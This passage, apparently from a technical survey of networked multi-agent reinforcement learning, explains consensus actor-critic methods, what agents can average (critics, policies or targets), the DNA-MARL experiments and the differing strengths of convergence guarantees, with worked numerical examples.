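1. It observes the next state s′ and its own reward rⁱ, and updates the running average: μⁱ ← (1 − β)μⁱ + βrⁱ, where β is the critic's learning rate.
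2. It picks its next action from its policy, and observes the whole team's next joint action a′.
3. It computes a local TD error, using μⁱ from before step 1: δⁱ = rⁱ − μⁱ + Q(s′, a′; ωⁱ) − Q(s, a; ωⁱ).
4. It makes a provisional correction to its critic: ω̃ⁱ = ωⁱ + β δⁱ ∇Q(s, a; ωⁱ).
5. It computes the local advantage Aⁱ from the critic it had before the correction, and improves its policy: θⁱ ← θⁱ + α Aⁱ ∇ log πⁱ(aⁱ | s), where α is the actor's learning rate.
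6. It sends ω̃ⁱ to its neighbours and takes the weighted average: ωⁱ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ω̃ʲ.

An example with two agents whose critics are identical shows what step 6 achieves. Both critics predict 0.2 for the current state and action and 0.5 for the next, and both agents' running averages of reward are 1. The agents receive rewards of 3 and −1, so their TD errors are 2.3 and −1.7. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one table entry per prediction, the corrected entries are 0.43 and 0.03, and their equally weighted average is 0.23. A central trainer using the mean reward of 1 would compute a TD error of 0.3 and also raise the prediction from 0.2 to 0.23.

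This works because, for fixed policies, the value of the average reward is the average of the values of the individual rewards. Each agent's correction pulls its critic towards the value of its own reward, and the averaging balances these pulls.

The actor must learn more slowly than the critic, because the critic's estimates go out of date whenever the policies change. The agents update both at every step, but the ratio of the actor's learning rate α to the critic's learning rate β shrinks towards zero. For example, if α is 1/t^0.9 and β is 1/t^0.6 at step t, the actor's rate is about 1/8 of the critic's after 1,000 steps and about 1/63 after a million. According to Cheruiyot and colleagues, the actor is then effectively learning from a critic that has nearly converged.

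*Decentralized Deterministic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grosnit, Cai and Wynter, 2021) adapted the method to deterministic policies with continuous actions. The critic and the averaging stay almost the same, and the actor step resembles MADDPG's.

### The state-value algorithm

The other algorithm's critic, V(s; vⁱ), takes only the state as input. This makes the critic smaller but creates a problem for the actor. In the two-agent example, agent 1's local TD error was 2.3, so agent 1 would strongly reinforce its last action, even though the team's TD error was only 0.3. Agreement between the critics doesn't fix this, because the agent's own reward enters the TD error directly.

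Each agent therefore also learns a model R(s, a; λⁱ) of the team's average reward. It first corrects the model towards its own reward:

λ̃ⁱ = λⁱ + β ( rⁱ − R(s, a; λⁱ) ) ∇R(s, a; λⁱ)

and then averages λ̃ⁱ with its neighbours. A single prediction that minimises the total squared error against several numbers is their mean, so the agents' models approach the average reward. With rewards of 3 and −1, the best shared prediction is 1. The actor then uses a TD error with the model's prediction in place of the private reward:

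δ̃ⁱ = R(s, a; λⁱ) − μⁱ + V(s′; vⁱ) − V(s; vⁱ)

An accurate model lowers agent 1's learning signal from 2.3 to 0.3. The critic still learns from the private reward, as in the action-value algorithm.

| | Action-value algorithm | State-value algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns besides its policy | Q(s, a; ω) | V(s; v) and the reward model R(s, a; λ) |
| Joint actions it must observe | The current one and the next | The current one |
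| What it sends to neighbours | ω | v, λ and the running average μ |
| What drives the actor | The local advantage | The TD error with the modelled reward |

The state-value algorithm doesn't need the next joint action, but its reward model takes the current one as input, so agents must still observe their teammates' actions. Its messages aren't necessarily shorter either, because the reward model may need as many parameters as an action-value critic.

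Researchers still build on this version. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it with discounted rewards, so agents do not need the running average and send only v and λ. They write that the local steps are generally biased with respect to the team's objective and that consensus corrects the bias.

### When learning outruns averaging

Consensus corrects that bias only if the agents average their critics often enough for the learning rate. Consider a task that lasts one step and offers no choice of action, so that each critic is a single number predicting the reward. On the ring of four, agent 1 always earns 8 and the others earn 0, so the team's value is the average, 2. Without messages, the critics would settle at 8, 0, 0 and 0. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and one round of averaging per step, they settle at 2.14, 2.05, 1.76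 and 2.05, close to the correct value of 2.

If one agent on a ring of twenty earns 40 and the others earn nothing, the team's value is again 2. With the same learning rate, the rewarded agent's critic settles at 7.9 and the critic on the far side of the ring at 0.08. The critics still average 2, but individually they are badly wrong, because each learning step pulls them back towards their own agents' rewards before averaging has spread those rewards around the ring. A learning rate of 0.01 narrows the range to between 1.3 and 3.3 but slows learning.

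*Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022) gives a general bound with the same structure. The first part is the critics' initial disagreement, which fades with each round of averaging. The second is the disagreement that each learning step adds in proportion to its learning rate, which fades at the same pace. Zhang and colleagues remove the leftover error by shrinking the learning rate towards zero. Agents can instead average several times per learning step, but this requires more messages. Deep reinforcement learning often uses a fixed learning rate, so on a large, sparse network it is worth checking how far the critics disagree.

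### What the agents must already see

The 2018 method is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026). But it assumes that every agent sees the full state and the joint action, which is a strong assumption for a method meant to replace a central trainer.

The assumption holds if a camera above the arena shows every robot the same picture. But if the state consists of what the separate robots sense, each robot's observations have to reach all the others at every step, and the algorithm's messages don't include them. A team that can do this could usually send the same data to a central trainer. Only one reward per agent per step remains private, so the team could also average the rewards directly instead of the critics.

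The critics must also share one architecture for averaging their parameters to make sense. For example, the average of parameter 7 would be meaningless if it weighted distance to the goal in one critic and battery charge in another. The policies can differ, because each stays with its own agent. A drone and a rover could therefore train together if their critics take the same inputs.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks can distort their predictions, even when the networks share an architecture. In a linear critic, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the predictions, but this isn't generally true of neural networks. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by two parameters in turn. If one agent has the parameters 2 and 0.5 and the other has 0.5 and 2, both predict x, but a network with their averaged parameters, 1.25 and 1.25, predicts about 1.56x. Starting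 from identical networks and averaging often should make such mismatches less likely, but the balancing argument behind the method is exact only for linear critics, and the 2018 convergence theorem is also limited to them.

### Overwriting the critic or penalising disagreement

The algorithms above overwrite each critic with a weighted average. Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, call this a hard consensus update. They also propose a soft one, in which each agent keeps its own critic but adds a penalty for disagreement to the error it minimises:

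loss = (squared TD error) + ζ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖ωⁱ − ωʲ‖² / ‖ωʲ‖²

The coefficient ζ sets how much weight agreement gets relative to fitting the agent's own data. Soft updates don't reduce communication, because an agent still needs its neighbours' parameters to compute the penalty.

Bolliger and colleagues introduced the penalty because they found that overwriting critics could destabilise training. In a simulated task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the two updates performed similarly for small teams. With ten agents, training was unstable with hard updates and stable with soft ones. Soft updates also worked better when updating was more aggressive. Ordinary MADDPG was unstable with ten agents too, so overwriting may not fully explain the instability.

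The two kinds of update are similar. Suppose two agents' private functions are lowest at 0 and 4, and the team's best answer is 2. With equal weights and a fixed step size of 0.1, decentralised gradient descent settles at 1.82 and 2.18. The agents never quite agree because, as Mokhtari, Ling and Ribeiro (2015) explain in *Network Newton*, the procedure is equivalent to minimising the private functions plus a squared penalty on disagreement, weighted by one divided by the step size. In that setting, averaging with a fixed step size is a soft update, and a smaller step size penalises disagreement more heavily. The equivalence isn't exact for critics because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the critics' TD update doesn't follow the gradient of any well-defined objective.

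A squared penalty leaves some disagreement because it becomes very weak when the agents nearly agree, whereas a penalty on the absolute difference keeps its full strength. *Exact Decentralized Optimization via Explicit ℓ₁ Consensus Penalties* (2025) shows that such a penalty can produce exact agreement. In the two-agent example, any weight of 2 or more brings both agents to 2.

Because the penalty of Bolliger and colleagues divides by the size of the neighbour's parameters, it also has the side effect of pulling larger parameters more strongly than smaller ones. If two critics have one parameter each, with values 1 and 2, the pull on the larger is four times as strong as the pull on the smaller, so they meet below their average of 1.5. A team that wants each agent's reward to count equally in the average would do better to drop the division, or to divide by the same number for both agents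 on each link.

Hard updates can also change the critics gradually. An agent that keeps a weight of 0.9 on its own critic moves only a tenth of the way towards its neighbours in each round. If overwriting disrupts training, this is the simpler remedy to try first, since the averaging still preserves the total. However, it also slows the spread of information, which was already the main difficulty on the ring of twenty.

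## Choosing what the agents average

Networked agents can average their critics, their policies, or the targets that their critics learn to predict, and some methods average all three.

| What the agents average | Consensus update | What must be alike |
|---|---|---|
| Critic parameters | ωⁱ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ω̃ʲ | The critics' architecture and inputs |
| Policy parameters | θⁱ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ θ̃ʲ | The policies' architecture, inputs and actions, and the right response to each observation |
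| Targets | yⁱ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yʲ | The scale of the rewards and the time steps that the targets refer to |

Here ω̃ and θ̃ are an agent's parameters after its own learning step. The target is the reward plus the discounted value predicted for the agent's next observation, yⁱ = rⁱ + γV(o′ⁱ; ωⁱ), so agents using target consensus exchange one number per time step instead of a whole network's parameters. Agents could also average only their rewards, mainly to reduce communication.

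### What averaged critics miss

When every agent sees the full state, all the critics evaluate the same situation, and averaging them gives an estimate of the team's value. Under partial observability, they evaluate different situations. Suppose two foraging agents each see only their own surroundings, and each earns 1 if it is next to fruit and 0 otherwise. After averaging, both critics predict 1 next to fruit and 0 elsewhere. If agent 1 is next to fruit and agent 2 isn't, the critics predict 1 and 0, although the team's value is 0.5.

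The averaged critic predicts what an agent in a given position earns for itself, so an agent that clears a path for its teammate still gets no credit. With target consensus, the agents average their targets of 1 and 0, and both train their critics on 0.5. Each critic then learns to predict the team's reward as accurately as its own agent's observations allow. Varela and colleagues, who introduced target consensus for this purpose, argue that averaging critics is enough for cooperation only when the critics are linear and the agents see the full state.

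Averaging the targets also brings back the credit assignment problem of a shared reward, because a forager that wandered learns from the same target as the one that found the fruit. The resulting noise averages out over many episodes, but it slows learning in tasks where each agent's own reward was already a good signal.

### What a shared policy can cost

In policy consensus, each agent improves its policy with its own critic and then averages its policy parameters with those of its neighbours. Like parameter sharing in CTDE, this pools the team's experience, but it also lets neighbours learn how the agent behaves. Another drawback is that averaging pushes all the agents towards the same policy.

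Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a game in which this price is very high. An even number of agents, N, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If they all use one policy that chooses 0 with probability p, the expected reward is

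J(p) = 2 pᴺᐟ² (1 − p)ᴺᐟ²

This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ᴺ, or 1/2ᴺ⁻¹. With four agents, the 16 combinations are then equally likely and only 0011 and 1100 are rewarded, so the team's average reward is 1/8. With ten agents, it is 1/512.

*Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) restates the game with only the first of these splits rewarded but keeps the result of 1/2ᴺ⁻¹. With one winning split the correct figure is 1/2ᴺ, or 1/16 for four agents, so the loss is still exponential in the number of agents.

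Policy consensus is looser than strict sharing because the policies can differ between rounds of averaging, but each round undoes the agents' specialisation. Suppose two agents play this game with one parameter each, the log-odds of choosing 0. If training has brought the parameters to 3 and −3, one agent chooses 0 and the other chooses 1, each 95% of the time, and the team earns 0.91. Averaging sets both parameters to 0, so each agent again chooses 0 half the time and the team earns 0.5.

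### When one policy is enough

Chen and colleagues define a class of games, homogeneous Markov games, in which sharing a policy should lose nothing. The definition has three conditions:

1. All agents have the same set of actions, and the state splits into one local state per agent, s = (s¹, …, sᴺ), with the same possible values for each.
2. Shuffling the agents changes nothing except the labels. For any permutation M, P(Ms′ | Ms, Ma) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(Ms, Ma) = M R(s, a), where R lists the agents' rewards.
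3. Each agent sees the full state from its own point of view, through a one-to-one function oⁱ(s). If two agents swap local states, they also swap observations.

A team of identical robots that must cover several landmarks fits this description if each robot sees the positions of all the others relative to itself. So do StarCraft teams with a single type of unit. A team that mixes small, fast robots with large, slow ones doesn't fit, and neither does a simulated robot whose body parts are separate agents.

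The theorem is that, in such a game,

max J(π) over all joint policies = max J(π) over joint policies with π¹ = … = πᴺ

where the policies on the right take the observations oⁱ(s) as input. To prove it, Chen and colleagues swap the local states of agents i and j. Because the game is symmetric, there should be an optimal joint policy in which agent i does in the original state what agent j does in the swapped one. Agent i's observation in the original state is also the same as agent j's in the swapped state. One function from observations to actions can therefore serve both.

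This argument fails when two agents have identical local states. Swapping them then changes nothing, so the proof would need an optimal policy in which both agents behave identically, and there may not be one. For example, Kuba and colleagues' two-agent game has a single state and pays 1 whenever the agents choose differently. It meets all three conditions as written, yet the best shared policy earns only 1/2. The theorem needs a further condition, for instance that no two agents ever have the same local state. Robots that can't occupy the same spot satisfy this.

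Labels, such as the identity numbers often used with shared networks, can supply the missing difference. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single policy can reproduce every agent's own best policy if the agents' observations never overlap. Chen and colleagues gave each agent in the half-and-half game a unique local state and trained teams of 10 and 50. Learning converged with and without policy consensus, and was slightly faster with it. But they also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one, which makes the game much easier to learn.

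A network that can represent separate roles may still learn them slowly. Only agent 5 trains the part of the network that responds to the number 5, so when ten agents average with equal weights, its corrections to that part shrink to a tenth of their size.

Labels matter even more when agents differ physically. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a game in which the same action means different things for two kinds of agents. If the shared policy can't distinguish the two kinds, the loss again grows exponentially with the number of agents.

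### Interchangeable agents with different jobs

In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) distinguish between agents being interchangeable and agents behaving alike. They count two agents as the same type if exchanging them, and relabelling states, actions and observations to match, only relabels the value of every possible joint policy. A common reward doesn't guarantee that agents are of the same type.

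All four agents in the half-and-half game are of one type by this test. Exchanging agents 1 and 2 leaves both winning splits unchanged, and exchanging the first pair with the second turns one winning split into the other. But a shared policy without labels earns only 1/8, because the agents have to act differently at the same time. Before averaging policies, a designer should therefore check both whether the agents are built alike and whether two agents with the same observation would ever need to act differently.

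Experiments on policy consensus give mixed results. Chen and colleagues trained teams of 15 and 30 agents on navigation, pushing and predator–prey tasks, with each agent observing only its ten nearest teammates. Policy consensus helped in every comparison where the agents also learned when and with whom to communicate. When every agent communicated with every other, policy consensus sometimes made results worse, as in the predator–prey task. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents with similar policies explore less.

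*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which extends the work by Kuba and colleagues, reports tests on five tasks where each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body. HAPPO, which gives each agent its own policy, generally scored higher than MAPPO with a shared policy. HAPPO also updates its agents one after another instead of simultaneously, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

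When agents have separate policies, the order of updates matters because changes that each raise the reward alone can lower it when combined. In another example by Kuba and colleagues, the reward is the product of two agents' numbers, which start at −0.25 and 0.25 on average. Agent 1 can raise the expected reward from −0.06 to 0.19 by increasing its number by 1, and agent 2 can do the same by decreasing its number by 1. If both make these changes at once, the expected reward falls to −0.56. Updating in turn avoids this, but a networked team would have to agree on an order and pass each change along.

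### Why averaging neural networks can fail

Averaging two neural networks can do more than distort their predictions. It can erase everything the agents have learned, even when they should behave identically. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough to compute f(x) = x:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

A second network can compute the same function with the two units in the opposite order.

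| | Input weights | Output weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Network B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same output for every input, but averaging their parameters produces a network that always outputs 0. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same order in networks that start from different random parameters. This problem affects both critics and policies. Target consensus avoids it by averaging predictions instead of parameters.

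If the agents start from the same network, each unit begins with the same role in every agent's copy. Suppose both agents start from network A, and training changes the input weights to 1.1 and −1 for one agent and to 1 and −0.9 for the other. The averaged network has input weights of 1.05 and −0.95, and its predictions are exactly the average of the two networks' predictions. When several layers change at once, the match is only approximate, and it gets worse the longer the agents train between rounds.

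In the algorithms of Varela and colleagues, all the critics start from the average of their initial parameters. Averaging N independent random networks shrinks a typical weight by a factor of about √N, which could slow early learning. If the agents instead agreed on one random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values, they would all start with the same network, with weights of the usual size, and would need to send only the seed.

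### How DNA-MARL combines the three

The method of Varela and colleagues, DNA-MARL, takes its name from "double networked averaging". Its actor-critic version works as follows:

1. Each agent acts for an episode, using only its own observations, and records its own rewards.
2. It computes a target yⁱ for every time step of the episode.
3. The agents average their lists of targets over K communication rounds, which gives each agent a team target ȳⁱ.
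4. Each agent adjusts its critic to reduce (ȳⁱ − V(oⁱ; ωⁱ))², and its policy along (ȳⁱ − V(oⁱ; ωⁱ)) ∇ log πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ).
5. Every few episodes, the agents also average their critic and policy parameters over K rounds.

In the tests, only one randomly chosen pair of agents could communicate in each round. The actor-critic version averaged parameters every ten episodes, using five rounds each time. With three agents, each round halves the squared disagreement on average, so five rounds leave about 3% of it.

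Three of the six tasks were versions of level-based foraging, in which several agents must work together to collect some of the fruit. The agents see only two squares in each direction, and only those that pick up the fruit earn a reward. In the other three tasks, agents move around a 2D plane. In Adversary, two teammates protect a landmark from an adversary. In Spread, three agents spread out over three landmarks. In Tag, three slow predators chase faster prey, and only the predator that makes the catch earns the 10 points.

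Varela and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds, tested it at 41 points during training and reported the highest average score. The central critic saw all observations and the team reward, and the agents trained with it shared parameters. The critic-consensus baseline was the state-value algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, with neural networks and only local observations.

| Task | Central critic | DNA-MARL | Independent learning | Critic consensus alone |
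|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Adversary | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.30 | 16.46 |
| Spread | −92.19 | −91.96 | −94.39 | −93.49 |
| Tag | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.10 | 19.63 |

DNA-MARL came close to the central critic on every task, and the difference was statistically significant only on easy foraging. Critic consensus alone did worse than no communication on the three foraging tasks. This fits the argument that averaged critics don't represent the team's value when agents see different things. The benefit of team targets is clearest in tag, because a predator that blocks the prey's escape earns nothing itself. The scores come from each method's best point in training, so they don't show how stable training was.

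DNA-MARL also averages policies, which the critic-consensus baseline doesn't, so its lead could have come from either addition. Varela and colleagues separated the two in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which matter. Adding target consensus to critic consensus improved the results on easy and hard foraging, Tag and Spread. Adding policy consensus as well gave further gains on some tasks. The ablation used only five seeds, and its error bars were calculated as if five neighbouring test points from each run were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

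### Where target consensus did not help

Varela and colleagues also built a Q-learning version, which can learn from stored experience, but its results were less favourable. Its target uses each agent's highest predicted value for the next step, yⁱ = rⁱ + γ max Q(o′ⁱ, a′; θⁱ).

| Task | Central VDN | DNA-MARL | Independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
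| Foraging, hard | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Adversary | 9.64 | 12.51 | 13.61 |
| Spread | −94.77 | −93.06 | −92.69 |
| Tag | 23.27 | 15.77 | 15.54 |

Independent learners had the highest scores on Adversary and Spread. Target consensus had greatly helped the actor-critic version on Tag, but the Q-learning version did no better there than independent learning and far worse than VDN. In the ablation, the gains came from averaging parameters, while target consensus made foraging worse. Varela and colleagues suggest that agents may forage best when each heads for the nearest fruit regardless of the others, in which case the team's average reward only adds noise.

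This version used a single round of averaging, which leaves half the squared disagreement among three agents. But Varela and colleagues had tried five and ten rounds in a preliminary search and found that one round worked best. More communication alone would therefore probably not have fixed the problem.

They used PIC, another central method, as a stand-in for Chen and colleagues' policy-consensus method, whose code wasn't public. PIC scored 0.48 on easy foraging, well below independent learning. This is weak evidence about policy consensus, since PIC is a different algorithm that trains on all the agents' observations.

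VDN's lead on Tag may come from how it divides the team's value among the agents. Suppose two agents predict 2 and 4, and their targets are 3 and 1. With target consensus, both targets become 2, so the agents' errors are 0 and −2. VDN compares the total prediction of 6 with the total target of 4 and gives both agents an error of −2. Target consensus is harder for the agents, because each has to predict the team's average reward on its own.

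*Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) applies VDN's rule to networked agents by averaging TD errors instead of targets. In the example, the errors of 1 and −3 average to −1, and multiplying by the number of agents gives their sum, −2. The agents must know the size of the team, and the multiplication also magnifies any disagreement left after averaging. Even with one round per update, the method came close to central VDN across ten tasks.

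For agents with the same observation and action spaces, a second version also averages parameters and uses gradient tracking, in which each agent maintains an estimate of the team's average gradient. In the earlier example with private optima at 0 and 4, gradient tracking would remove the remaining disagreement and bring both agents to exactly 2, but such convergence is not guaranteed with neural networks. Sharing a policy can still fail when agents have the same observation and action spaces, as in the half-and-half game.

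### Matching the choice to the team

The table is for agents that have private rewards and want to maximise the team's average reward. If they average neural networks, they should start from the same parameters and average often.

| Agents and what they observe | What to average |
|---|---|
| Different kinds of agents; all see the full state and the joint action | Critic parameters; each agent keeps its own policy |
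| Interchangeable agents that never share a local state; all see the full state and the joint action | Critic and policy parameters |
| Different sensors or actions; each agent sees only its own observations | Targets, or TD errors for Q-learning; no parameters |
| Same sensors and actions, and the same observation calls for the same action; each agent sees only its own observations | Targets, critic parameters and policy parameters |
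| Same sensors and actions, but the agents must take on different roles | Targets and critic parameters; policy parameters only if the inputs identify the agent |
| A few distinct types of agent, each seeing only its own observations | Targets across the whole team; parameters only within each type |
| Similar agents whose own rewards already reflect what they contribute | Parameters only, with independent learning as a baseline; add targets only if they improve the result |

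## Checking which convergence guarantee applies

Papers on consensus methods often describe an algorithm as provably convergent, but the proofs differ greatly in strength. Some show only that the agents come to agree. Others show that the policies converge or, under strong conditions, that the team's performance gets close to the best possible.

### Five kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | What becomes small | What it leaves open |
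|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The distance between the agents' parameters | Whether the shared parameters are any good |
| Critic convergence | The critic's distance from the best that TD learning can find for a fixed policy | Whether the policy improves |
| Stationary point | The gradient of the team's reward, ∇J | Whether a better policy exists further away |
| Nash equilibrium | The most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone | Whether the agents could gain by changing together |
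| Global optimum | The gap between the team's reward and the best possible one | Nothing, for the kind of policies considered |

A convergence guarantee may hold only in the limit of unlimited training, or it may include a rate, which bounds the error after a given amount of training. Rates can be compared only if they bound the same kind of error. For example, one paper may bound the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient norm below ε, and another the number needed to bring the reward within ε of the best achievable.

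Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give a small game in which a stationary point is far from the optimum. Two agents each choose a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they choose differently. If the agents choose a with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

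Raising p changes J at a rate of 3q − 1, which is negative if the second agent chooses action *a* less than a third of the time. Two agents that both start below a third therefore move towards *b* and end up earning 1 instead of 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched to *a* alone would earn nothing. Varela and colleagues list the risk of settling on such a poor equilibrium among the limitations of the 2018 consensus method.

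The team can earn even less when the gradient is small. At p = q = 1/3, the gradient is zero and the team earns only 2/3. Policies tend to use log-odds or similar parameters, and the gradient for these shrinks as a policy becomes nearly deterministic. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.01, the squared gradient is about 0.0005, yet the agents almost always choose differently and earn 0.03. Further training would probably get the agents out of both situations, but a bound on the gradient doesn't rule them out.

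### How the 2018 proof works

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues proved that the agents reach agreement, the critics converge and the policies converge to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, but their theorem gives no rate for any of these results. The proof separates three processes that run at different speeds.

Agreement is the fastest. As in the earlier ring examples, averaging shrinks the disagreement e between the critics while learning adds to it:

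E‖e(t+1)‖² ≤ ρ E‖e(t) + β(t) y(t)‖²

Here y contains the agents' TD corrections, β is the critic's learning rate, and ρ is a number below 1 that depends on the network. Once the initial disagreement has decayed, the squared disagreement is at most a constant times β². The squared learning rates have a finite sum, so the disagreement goes to zero.

The next process is the learning of the averaged critic, ω̄. A linear critic predicts φ(s, a)ᵀω, where φ is a list of features, so the average of the agents' TD errors is

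r̄ − μ̄ + φ(s′, a′)ᵀω̄ − φ(s, a)ᵀω̄

where bars denote averages over the agents. A single learner with the averaged critic would compute exactly this error from the average reward. Apart from noise that averages out, ω̄ therefore follows a single-agent recursion whose limit is already known. Every agent ends up with the critic that a central trainer would have found with the same features.

The policies move slowest. Because the actor's learning rate shrinks faster than the critic's, the proof can treat the policies as fixed while analysing the critic, and the critic as fully trained while analysing the policies. The policies then climb to a stable resting point. If the features can't represent the true values, that point is only near a stationary point of J, because the expected policy update differs from the true gradient by

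E[ (φᵀω − Q) ∇ log πⁱ ]

A central trainer using the same features would make the same error.

### What each assumption is for

| Assumption in the 2018 theorem | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Linear critics without redundant features | The averaged TD errors no longer match the TD error of the averaged critic, and TD learning may diverge even with one agent |
| Every agent sees the full state and the joint action | The critics take different inputs, so their average need not represent the team's value |
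| Learning rates have infinite sums, but their squares have finite sums | Learning stops too early, or noise and disagreement never die out |
| The actor learns more slowly than the critic | The policies may follow out-of-date values |
| The network is connected on average over time | Each separate group learns only from its own rewards |
| The mixing matrix has rows that sum to one, and columns that do so on average | Some agents' rewards count for too much |
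| Every action keeps a positive probability, and every state stays reachable | The team stops collecting data on some actions or states |
| Rewards and policy parameters stay within fixed limits | One extreme value can undo earlier progress |

Learning rates of 1/t^0.6 for the critic and 1/t^0.9 for the actor satisfy the third and fourth conditions. A rate of 1/t² doesn't, because the steps add up to only 1.64, and the critic may need to move further than that. Without connectivity, agents can learn different values. Suppose a ring of four agents breaks into two pairs, and one agent earns 8 while the others earn nothing. That agent's pair learns a value of 4 and the other pair learns a value of 0, although the team's value is 2.

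Violating an assumption doesn't always matter in practice. Training often works with deep critics, even though they violate the assumption that critics are linear. A disconnected network or an unbalanced mixing matrix is more serious, because the agents then maximise the wrong objective even if the other assumptions hold.

The extension to deterministic policies by Grosnit and colleagues also assumes linear critics and a fully visible state. Its on-policy version maximises the long-run reward, but its off-policy version, in which a separate policy explores, maximises only the immediate reward in the states that the exploring policy visits. In the corridor with the apple, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns nothing, so the off-policy objective would give the robot no reason to take it.

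### Training the actor and the critic at the same speed

Slowing the actor down makes training slower, and practitioners usually update the actor and the critic at similar speeds. Luo and Li (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, who also proved the disagreement bound described earlier, showed that this can work with linear critics. They set the learning rates of the actor, critic and reward model all proportional to 1/√K, where K is the planned number of steps. The average squared gradient during training is then at most of order

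log²K / √K + approximation error + sampling error

The number of steps needed to bring the first term below ε grows roughly as ε⁻². This matches the rate for earlier methods that almost finish training the critic before every policy update. Because of the logarithm, going from a million steps to 100 million reduces the first term about 5.6-fold instead of tenfold.

The proof relies on the fact that the critic's ideal parameters change smoothly as the policies change. Luo and Li follow a single combined quantity:

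−J + (critic's squared error) + (reward model's squared error)

A policy step raises J but also moves the critic's target, which can increase the critic's error. With suitable constants, the gain in J and the critic's learning outweigh that increase.

More training doesn't remove the other two terms, the approximation error and the sampling error. The approximation error disappears if the critic and reward model are complete tables. The sampling error arises because the agents learn from the states they visit in the long run, while a discounted objective gives more weight to early states. Its bound is proportional to (1 − γ)², so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bound a hundredfold, other things being equal.

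### Value propagation with nonlinear functions

Qu, Mannor and colleagues (2019), in *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a rate for nonlinear functions by changing what the agents optimise. They add a bonus for randomness with weight λ and look for values and policies that satisfy

V(s) = r̄(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − λ Σ log πⁱ(aⁱ | s)

for every state and joint action. The agents minimise the squared difference between the two sides. Each keeps its policy to itself, but they average their value networks and an auxiliary network, which corrects a bias that would come from sampling only one next state.

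Qu and colleagues prove that the method approaches a stationary point of this loss at a rate of O(1/T), where T is the number of updates. The functions must have smooth gradients, which excludes ReLU networks. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of stored experience, batch sizes that grow as √T, and an auxiliary network accurate enough to keep gradient errors on the order of 1/√T.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a high reward, though. The sum of log πⁱ has one term per agent, so separate policies can satisfy the equation exactly only if the agents' contributions are additive. VDN has the same restriction. In the two-agent game the contributions aren't additive, and the solution depends on the stored experience. If that experience comes from agents that each chose a independently with probability x, the average reward is 2x for choosing a and 1 − x for choosing b. Even the policies that minimise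 the loss exactly will therefore favour b if x is below one third.

### A global guarantee for deep critics

Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025) describe their theorem in *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* as the first global convergence result for multi-agent deep actor-critic methods. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) appeared at about the same time, has a similar aim, and also bounds the error of neural critics.

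For each policy update, the method of Zhang, Oh and colleagues goes through four steps:

1. Each agent trains its critic on its own rewards for K steps, starting from a network that all the agents share.
2. The agents average their critics over several communication rounds.
3. They act for M more steps, and each agent records its TD error at every step.
4. They average these lists of TD errors over several rounds, and each agent uses the result to update its policy.

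Step 4 replaces the reward model of the 2018 state-value algorithm. Both the step and the model keep private rewards from driving the policy updates. The agents could avoid the exchange in step 4 by weighting their actions by the critic's Q instead, but in an experiment, rewards fell during training with Q and rose with averaged TD errors.

The theorem bounds the gap between the team's reward and the best possible one by a sum of errors:

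| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Too few policy updates, T | More updates; the error shrinks as 1/T |
| Noise in each policy update | More steps M per update; the error shrinks as √(N/M) |
| Incomplete critic training | More critic steps K; the error shrinks as K^(−1/4) |
| Incomplete averaging | More communication rounds |
| Averaging networks after nonlinear training | Deeper networks |
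| The best critic network is still inaccurate | A more expressive network |
| The policies' gradients can't represent the advantage | Often nothing, if each agent has its own policy |

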